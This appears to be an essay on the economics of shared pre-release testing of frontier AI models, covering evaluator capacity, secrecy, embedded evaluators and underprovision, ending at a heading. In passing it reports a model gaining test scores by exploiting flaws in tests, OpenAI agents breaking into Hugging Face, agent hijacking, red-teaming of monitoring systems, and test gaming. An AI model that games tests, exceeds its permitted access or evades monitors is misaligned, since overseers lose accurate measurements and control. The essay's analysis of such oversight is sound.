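# Shared Capacity for Testing AI Models Before Release: Public Good, Common Pool and Allocation

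## What a shared evaluation is and the economic terms needed to discuss it

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. The models discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Testers want to know, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, help a novice make a chemical weapon, or deceive the people who supervise it. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, do much of this testing themselves. Since 2023, a small number of government institutes, non-profit organisations and specialist firms have also done some, usually by agreement with the developer. These third-party evaluators have limited staff, computing power and secure facilities, and several developers call on the same ones. Because this capacity is shared,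 the economic terms for shared resources are useful for discussing how much of it should exist, who should pay for it and whose model should be tested first.

### Who tests frontier models

A developer's own staff know the model best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement internal testing but does not replace it. The usual argument for outside assessment is that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. At a 2024 workshop described by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

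Two of the main outside bodies belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) tests models for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber-attack, for autonomous behaviour and for the strength of their safeguards. The institute does this before and after deployment, according to the UK government. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its focus as cybersecurity,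 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, is best known for estimating the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Apollo Research looks for deception, including deliberate underperformance on tests. Commercial testers include Irregular, which OpenAI names as one of its outside cybersecurity partners, and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI and has run roughly 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

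"Shared" means that the same few bodies serve several developers. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. AISI has published tests of models from, or partnerships with, all of these developers except xAI. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September it had also tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic. Apollo has also worked on models from both companies. Nobody outside the industry can compile a complete list of who tests for whom, because some developers don't disclose their testers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, notes that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors, and counts this among the field's reporting gaps.

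### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

Work starts before the evaluator sees the model. The two sides agree on the scope of the test, and above all on the claim it should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do a certain thing when testers push it hard, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that it outperforms another model under equal conditions. Each needs a different set-up. Lawyers settle confidentiality and, where the evaluator accepts it, payment. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation that does not depend on the result (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). This stage takes time from senior staff and lawyers on both sides. AISI said in October 2024 that it also designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the report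 before the model arrives, so that the days of access go to testing (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*).

Then the developer gives evaluators access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from black-box, where evaluators send requests and read the answers, to white-box, where they can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. AISI wants both the version meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests, since a refusal hides what the model can do. The developer decides how much access to grant, if any. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI before release while giving access to similar US organisations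 (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times). Testing is also voluntary in the US, where an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Access takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to supervise it, and space in the evaluator's secure facilities. It also starts the access window, the period in which the evaluator can work with the model before release. The window often lasts only days, and the evaluator cannot recover any day it is unable to use.

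Next, engineers adapt the test software. A model that acts over many steps needs a surrounding program, the harness, which gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. The harness can determine the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant parts in view. Much of this software can be reused from one model to the next. AISI, for instance, wrote an open-source framework called Inspect, and METR has moved its own tests onto it. Engineers still need time to fit and check the software for each new model, and to isolate the tests from the outside world. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a misconfiguration at Irregular let models reach the public internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

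Elicitation, or drawing out the model's full ability, is the most open-ended step. Testers try better prompts, extra tools, further training and ways around the safeguards, because an attacker would try them too. They tune on one set of tasks and score on another so that the tuning doesn't inflate the score. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because failure after a week may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers have not yet found how to bring it out. The work mainly takes expert time, and AISI said it had not settled how much elicitation to do on each model in the time available.

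Running the tests takes computing power, which evaluators count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scoring can be automatic, but people still have to review what the model did. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for example, the model first appeared able to handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that it had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

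How long an evaluation takes depends on its depth. In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers. The first consisted of automated tests that ran within a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The standard tier included manual work and took one to two weeks. The elevated tier took several weeks and involved full expert probing and sometimes trials with human participants. A worrying result in a lighter tier triggered the next.

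Running a test can also compromise its secrecy. If the questions end up in training data, later models may do well from memory. Scale's head of policy gave this reason for not publishing the chemistry questions, and AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

The evaluator then reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to change its safeguards before release. This takes writing and review time from the evaluator and attention from the developer's safety team. Publication comes last and is not certain. Under OpenAI's standard terms, assessors submit their text for its written approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was a check for confidential material. AISI does not release all its results, because they often contain sensitive information. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November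 2026, according to an Associated Press story carried in Spanish by the Mexican broadcaster N+ (*Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*). Publishing a finished report takes little work beyond the final review, so an unpublished evaluation uses nearly as many staff weeks as a published one.

### The Mythos Preview evaluation of April 2026

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates these inputs. Anthropic judged the model's gain in capability so large that it withheld the model from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

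The institute used two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a set of separate puzzles in which a model must find a hidden piece of text in a target system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long operation from beginning to end. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how scorers group these steps into 9 milestones, so that a model that doesn't finish still gets partial credit. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the whole range.

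Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, since the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range.

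With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so it is clear that the model can finish the range but much less certain how often it would. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could by itself be chance, though the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

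The ranges are also easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Testing one model on one range took ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each, or as much as a billion tokens in total. AISI did not state the staff hours. The range can be reused without wearing out. AISI had already run it on earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and within weeks GPT-5.5 became the second model to solve one of the institute's simulations. But an analyst who spent an afternoon reading Mythos transcripts could not spend that afternoon on GPT-5.5. The range is also becoming outdated, as AISI expects that environments without defences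 will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart.

### The economic vocabulary

In economics, a good is anything people value that takes effort or resources to supply, including services. Two properties matter most for how people share a good. It is rival when one party's use leaves less for others, which is true of an analyst's afternoon but not of the text of a published report. It is excludable when its supplier can keep would-be users out at reasonable cost, as a cinema does with tickets. Both properties come in degrees, and combining them gives four types of good.

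| Type of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | No, or only at high cost | Fish in the open sea |
| Club good | No, until it becomes crowded | Yes | A half-empty cinema |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting |

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a criminal uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears a cost of a release decision it did not make. A published warning about what a model can do is a positive externality for network owners who use it to protect themselves but neither asked for the test nor paid for it.

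Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving its cost to others. Suppose a flood wall costs £10,000 and would save each of ten households £3,000. The wall is well worth building, because it would save them £30,000 in total. But no household would build it alone, and each does best if the other nine pay, because the wall protects every house whether or not its owner contributes. If enough households wait for the others to pay, the wall won't be built.

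The marginal benefit of a good is the benefit of one more unit of it, and it usually falls as the quantity grows. OpenAI's playbook cites AISI's cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If the first 10 million tokens earn a score of 100, the next 90 million add at most 59 points, an average of under 7 for each further 10 million. Test scores are only a proxy for benefit, though. If the extra tokens let a model complete the last step of an attack it had never finished before, a small gain in score may change a release decision.

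Whether something is a public good doesn't depend on who owns or funds it. A town swimming pool is publicly owned, but it isn't a public good because its turnstile can keep people out. It is a club good on a quiet morning, when there is room for everyone, but close to a private good on a hot Saturday, when each swimmer takes up room that another wanted.

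## Whether evaluation is a public good, a common pool or a club good

Evaluation combines several things that people share in different ways, so it doesn't fit any single one of the four types of good. AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview took analysts' time, used a cyber range that AISI keeps for later models, and produced a report that anyone can read. Under the rules of late 2026, the main parts of evaluation fall into the following types.

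| Part of an evaluation | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished findings | No | Yes | Club good |
| Open test software | No | No | Public good |
| Secret test suites | No, until a developer trains on them | Yes | Club good |
| Evaluator time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Secure facilities | Only when full | Yes | Club good, or private good when full |
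| Lower risk to the public | No | No | Public good |

### The parts of the bundle

Published findings are a public good. A hospital's security team and a bank can both read the Mythos Preview report without using it up, and AISI has no practical way to stop either of them. Unpublished findings can also be shared without being used up, but whoever holds them decides who sees them, so they are a club good with very few members. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using a version with five passages that are missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic's reason for such arrangements, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and the public gets the evaluators' evidence and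 conclusions.

Publishing a finished report costs little, so the parties mostly decide which of these two kinds a finding will be. The evaluator doesn't always push for publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. For that reason, METR offered participants a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

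Open test software, like a published report, is a public good. Anyone can download AISI's Inspect framework, and a download takes nothing from the next user. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for more public, standardised testing tools because he thinks the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities. (Taylor runs an AI company and, according to his biography there, set up CAISI.) The engineering time needed to adapt the software to a new model is still rival.

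Secure facilities are a club good while they have free desks and processors, and close to a private good once they are full.

When people call evaluation a public good, most of them probably mean the reduction in risk. If a test leads a developer to strengthen its safeguards against cyber-attack, every network owner is a little safer, and nobody can supply that safety to one hospital while withholding it from the next. But some of the benefit is less public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites, with a success rate of about 50%. Fixing flaws like these mainly protects OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI can charge them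 for a safer product, but it can't charge a network owner who avoids an attack because a model was better guarded. The public good in evaluation is mainly this protection of people who aren't customers, which is also the part that leads to free riding.

Evaluation requires scarce work that the supplier can refuse to do, but much of what it produces is open to everyone. When people argue about whether there is enough evaluation, they are mostly arguing about these results. Disputes over whose model gets tested first are about how to allocate the work, above all evaluators' time.

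### The argument that evaluator time is a commons

One could argue that evaluator time is a common-pool resource, and an overused one, from three premises:

1. Evaluator time is rival, since an hour spent on one developer's model is not available for another's.
2. Nobody can keep developers from drawing on it at reasonable cost.
3. Each developer ignores the cost that its use imposes on the others.

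Evaluator time would be a common pool if one developer's use left less for the others and no developer could be excluded. If developers also ignored how their use affected one another, they would together use more of it than is good for them as a group, just as fishing fleets overfish open waters.

Evaluators' time is rival. Suppose eight analysts are free for three weeks, which makes 24 staff weeks, and two developers planning releases in the same month each want 16. If the first gets all 16, the second gets 8. The same constraint applies in real cases. METR lists an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and another in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Neither METR employee could spend those weeks on anyone else's systems.

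AI tools may loosen this constraint, though it isn't clear by how much. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. A person still has to check the agents' work. Know-how is less rival than analysts' time, since what an analyst learns from one model often helps with the next.

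The argument fails, at least under present rules, because evaluators can keep developers out. A developer needs the evaluator's consent to have a model tested, whereas a fishing boat can put out to sea without anyone's consent. The evaluator can decline, ask the developer to wait or offer a lighter test simply by sending an email.

The evaluator also needs the developer's consent. Anthropic, for example, reportedly decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This refusal shows that evaluator time reaches an unreleased model only when both parties agree, which is how private goods normally change hands. It is not evidence that evaluators can turn developers away, because here the developer turned down the service. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that METR at one stage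 had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers. The developer's veto seems to be stronger than the evaluator's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can "simply walk away without repercussion", which leaves evaluators little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules.

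A defender of the commons argument could reply that, in practice, evaluators can seldom use their right to refuse. A public institute meant to protect the public can hardly turn away the year's most capable model because it is fully booked. A non-profit that turns a developer away may not get access next time, and METR's care over its working relationships suggests that this is a real concern. I think this is the best case for the premise, but it covers only the handful of developers whose models everyone wants tested. An evaluator can ignore a start-up with almost no consequences. Evaluator time therefore looks less like the open sea than like a village pasture, which is closed to outsiders but hard to close to any villager.

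It is plausible that developers ignore the delays they cause one another, but this is hard to check from outside. A developer picks its release date to suit its own product and has no obvious reason to consider the testing days it takes from a rival. It may not even know that the rival is waiting. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes relationships with developers among the information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. But the evaluator sees all the requests it receives and can weigh them against each other even if the developers don't, whereas no one does this for boats in open fishing waters.

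### Rules that would create a commons

A law could take away the evaluator's power to refuse in two ways. It could require a public evaluator to test every model that a developer submits, or it could give developers a legal right to a test, which might seem only fair if the law also required a test before release. With the eight analysts above, an even split would then give two developers 12 staff weeks each instead of the 16 they want, and a third developer would reduce each share to 8. To keep access open, the law would also have to rule out prices and quotas, because a high enough fee or a cap on staff weeks would again exclude some use.

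Compulsory testing alone would not have this effect. Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models in June 2026, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. If such a rule required developers to find an auditor but let auditors choose their clients, evaluator time would remain a private good that developers had to buy. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement could reverse the present imbalance of power and seriously compromise model security.

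### Mutual secrecy as a cause of exclusion

Developers and evaluators keep tight control over whom they work with largely because each has secrets the other would like to see. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $P_E$ the information that the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, where "information" includes models, datasets and methods. Let $R_E$ be what the evaluator needs from the owner, and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

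Training data, for example, is in $P_M \cap R_E$. Developers guard it because it is costly to assemble, may contain private material and could expose them to copyright claims. Evaluators want to inspect it because a model trained on a test question may have memorized the answer. Developers and evaluators have the same conflict over the model's internal workings and the version without safeguards.

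The overlap in the other direction is less direct, because a developer may not need to read the evaluator's questions. But it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting the developer's secrets, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions. Most outside tests run on the developer's servers, so the developer could in principle record everything. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

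Secrets of this kind make exclusion the default. Each additional evaluator could leak the developer's secrets, so the developer admits few and binds each by contract. The evaluator similarly risks leaking its best questions each time it uses them with another developer. A newcomer can't quickly solve this with money, because it lacks the other side's trust.

Secrecy towards the developer can also limit what evaluators find. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but think evaluators could get many of the benefits of this help from deeper access, while giving up less independence.

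They also suggest some technical and institutional remedies. A trusted intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each needs, though developers would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that it is not logging an evaluator's questions, but they knew of no existing work on this. Secure hardware has been demonstrated, but the demonstration still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. If any of these worked, developers could safely admit more evaluators, but evaluator time would still be rival.

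### Secret tests and classified findings

Running a secret test on one model leaves every question intact for the next, so in that sense the test is not rival. What damages it is exposure: Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, go as far as to call a benchmark meaningless once developers can train models on its questions. The loss falls on the evaluator and on everyone who relied on the test, including other developers. It is an externality of the developer's training, and the evaluator can prevent it only by controlling who sees the questions. In other words, the test stays non-rival only as long as it stays excludable. (How quickly tests lose their value in practice is a question about the growth of capacity.)

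A developer may be able to spoil a test without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the conditions of the official test from signs such as steering position and engine running time, then adjusted the car's emission controls. AI developers can game a test more easily, since they usually know when one is taking place.

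This is a difficulty for Taylor's proposal, which covers public safety benchmarks as well as tools. Publishing the software that runs a test does little harm, but a fixed set of questions, once published, is free to everyone and soon becomes much less informative. The difficulty is smaller where testers can generate fresh problems and check the answers mechanically, as with mathematical proofs, but it is hard to see how they could do that when testing whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

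Classified findings can protect everyone while informing very few, in which case the information is a club good and the protection is a public good. Secrecy can be necessary for that protection. If CAISI had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI dealt with them, attackers could have exploited them. When a finding is secret, though, the protection depends entirely on what the few insiders do. A hospital is safer if the developer fixes the model, even if the hospital never hears of the finding. But if the remedy is for hospitals to change their own networks, the finding can't help them unless they can read it.

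Outsiders also have trouble telling whether evaluations have protected them. In September 2026 the US government released 132 pages of records on its framework for evaluating frontier models, after the group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the arrangement, still considered the framework largely secret. Taxpayers who fund evaluations under such a framework can't easily judge what they are getting.

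### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside one developer for a long period, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a developer uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

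Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

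According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish when negotiating the terms, because they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another concern was that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

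On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish.

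OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the evaluation. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's main assessment covers only one large training run, less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluator's team and chooses which staff they may speak to. The agreements do extend outside access, but on this evidence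 "employee-level" describes METR's access at Anthropic much better than any evaluator's at OpenAI.

Embedding matters for the supply of shared capacity because it ties up evaluators. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 104 staff weeks, more than thirty times the three staff weeks that METR spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. No other developer can use that time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough even for one developer, and compares them with the much larger teams of examiners that work inside big banks. If he is right, proper embedding would occupy far more of the existing evaluators than the pilots do.

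Embedding can also stop evaluators from sharing their know-how, the part of their work that is easiest to share. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Developers may therefore offer deeper access in return for exclusivity, and a ban on working for two developers at once would make that exchange explicit. So far, individual evaluators are dedicated to one developer more than organisations are, since METR as a whole still serves both companies.

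Dedicated staff can still produce a public good if their findings reach the public. METR's team at Anthropic serves no other developer, but it can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI is more restricted because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire's work is closest to an ordinary private service because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

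## Why evaluation may be underprovided

Much of the benefit of an evaluation goes to people who didn't pay for it. Economists expect such goods to be undersupplied, meaning that the combined value of one more unit to everyone affected would exceed its cost. The size of the shortfall depends on who benefits, who pays and whether anyone acts on the results.

### Samuelson's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson stated the standard test for a public good in 1954. In his definition of such a good, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reproduces, each person's consumption equals the total amount supplied. The value of one more unit is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each person, and supply should grow until that sum has fallen to the cost of the unit:

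$$\sum_i MB_i(G) = MC(G)$$

Here $G$ is the quantity supplied, $MB_i(G)$ is the marginal benefit to person $i$, and $MC(G)$ is the marginal cost.

Samuelson doubted that any market would meet this condition because, as Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician*, people can hide what the good is worth to them and hope that others will pay. A fund that charged developers according to their own estimates of what testing was worth would invite low estimates. Critics also told Samuelson that few real goods are purely public, and he agreed that most are blends of public and private goods. For evaluation, the condition applies only to the benefits that people share.

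An invented example shows how the condition works. Suppose an evaluator-month, one evaluator's work for a month, costs 6, where the unit could be thousands or tens of thousands of pounds. Four developers and the public benefit from the results. Once $G$ months have gone into testing, the next month is worth $10 - G/2$ to each developer and $30 - G$ to the public as a whole, and no value falls below zero. The values decline because testers look at the most worrying capabilities first.

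| Whose benefits count | Where buying stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $10 - G/2 = 6$ | 8 |
| Four developers together | $40 - 2G = 6$ | 17 |
| Developers and the public | $30 - G = 6$ | 24 |

The last equation omits the developers' values because they reach zero at 20 months. At that point the public still values another month at 10, so buying should continue until that value falls to 6.

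If the four developers act separately, they buy 8 months in total, a third of the optimum. Once one of them has bought 8, another month is worth exactly 6 to each of the others, so none of them gains by buying more.

A pool in which the four developers share the cost funds 17 months, which closes 9 months of the 16-month gap but captures almost nine-tenths of the possible gain in value. The total benefit to everyone, less the cost, is 416 at 8 months, 654.5 at 17 and 688 at 24. The high share depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the public valued the next month at $60 - G$, the optimum would rise to 54 months, but the pool would still stop at 17 and capture only about 42% of the possible gain. The developers don't count the public's benefit when deciding how many months to fund, so a pool they run could be nearly adequate or badly inadequate, depending on how much the public benefits.

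The optimum of 24 also assumes that raising money costs nothing. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, Bergstrom (1993) says the condition holds if taxes don't distort what people do. If raising 1 in tax cost society 1.2, a tax-funded month would cost 7.2 and the optimum would fall to 22.8, still well above what the pool would buy.

### Developers' private reasons to buy tests

Developers have their own reasons to pay for testing. A company whose model helps someone attack a hospital may face lawsuits, bad press and lost customers, and business customers may ask for outside assurance before they sign. The $10 - G/2$ in the example already includes these motives, which is why a developer acting alone buys 8 months rather than none. It is harder to say how much of the public's benefit a developer takes into account because of them.

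Liability can lead a developer to buy much more testing. Suppose the law makes one developer pay for half of the harm that testing would have prevented. The next month of testing is then worth $10 - G/2 + 15 - G/2$, or $25 - G$, to the developer, and it buys 19 months without any pool. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would buy 24, the full optimum. But in practice, the hospital would have to show that a model contributed to the attack, identify which one and prove that the developer was at fault. A developer also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that evaluators worry about most.

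Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the tests used to compare AI models, put this in general form. Their private producer makes tests and earns only part of what the tests are worth to society. Let $I$ be investment in a test's validity, $B$ the validity that results, $V(B)$ its social value and $C(I)$ its cost. Society does best where

$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

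The producer captures only a share $\alpha$ of the value, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and so it stops where

$$\alpha\,V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

The left side is now smaller at every level of investment, so the producer invests less, as long as extra validity brings diminishing value and rising cost (Proposition 4).

Proposition 4 gives the direction of the error but not its size. In the evaluator-month example, a seller of tests who could capture half of everyone's marginal benefit would supply about 19.3 months. A seller who captured a quarter would supply about 15.3, and one who captured a tenth only 3.3. The shortfall is therefore modest over a wide range of $\alpha$, the share captured, but grows quickly once $\alpha$ is small. Esposito and Zhang assume that $\alpha$ is below 1 and don't estimate it. Their wage data, from over a thousand professionals on the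 talent platform micro1, show that harder evaluation tasks pay a larger premium. This is evidence about the cost of good tests, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish the tests' full social value.

The share probably varies greatly between kinds of test. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, distinguishes ordinary assurance, which covers a narrower set of commercial risks and attracts paying customers on its own, from safety evaluations, which are more forward-looking and depend on grants, state contracts or legal requirements. A bank will pay to find out whether a customer-service model leaks account details, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent. A healthy commercial market is therefore weak evidence that there is enough testing for catastrophic risks.

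### Privileged groups and the temptation to leave a pool

Some groups supply a public good without any agreement. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even when nobody else contributes. The four developers are a privileged group. Eight months cost 48 and are worth 64 to a single developer, so any one of them would gain 16 by paying for all of it. A privileged group will have some of the good, but it can still have far too little. These developers end up with 8 months when 17 would be best for them.

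The public could also be the privileged member. If one government acted for everyone and counted all of the public's benefit, it would buy 24 months by itself and the developers would pay nothing. That would solve the problem of quantity, although taxpayers may object to paying 144 for tests worth 400 to the developers.

Some developers could also go ahead without the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup may gain even if only its own members contribute, but then faces its own free-rider problem. The example in the table shows how serious this can be, assuming that members split the cost equally and outsiders can use all of the results.

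| Developers in the pool | Months | Net gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 14 | 49 | 91 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 96 |
| 4 | 17 | 72.25 | none outside |

A pool can be useful without every developer, since two are enough to reach 14 months, but it is unstable. A member of the full pool gains 72.25, but if it left, the other three would still buy 16 months and it would gain 96 without paying. Each of those three would then have the same reason to leave, since it would gain 91 by leaving and 64 by staying. Either of the last two would also gain more by leaving (64) than by staying (49), so only one developer would end up paying.

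Real developers might not behave this way, because they deal with each other repeatedly, leaving the pool would be embarrassing, and members could keep some results from outsiders. Withholding results can make a pool more stable by giving developers a reason to pay for membership. But it also makes the results less public and wastes some of their value, because outsiders could have used them at almost no extra cost.

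### How public money displaces private money

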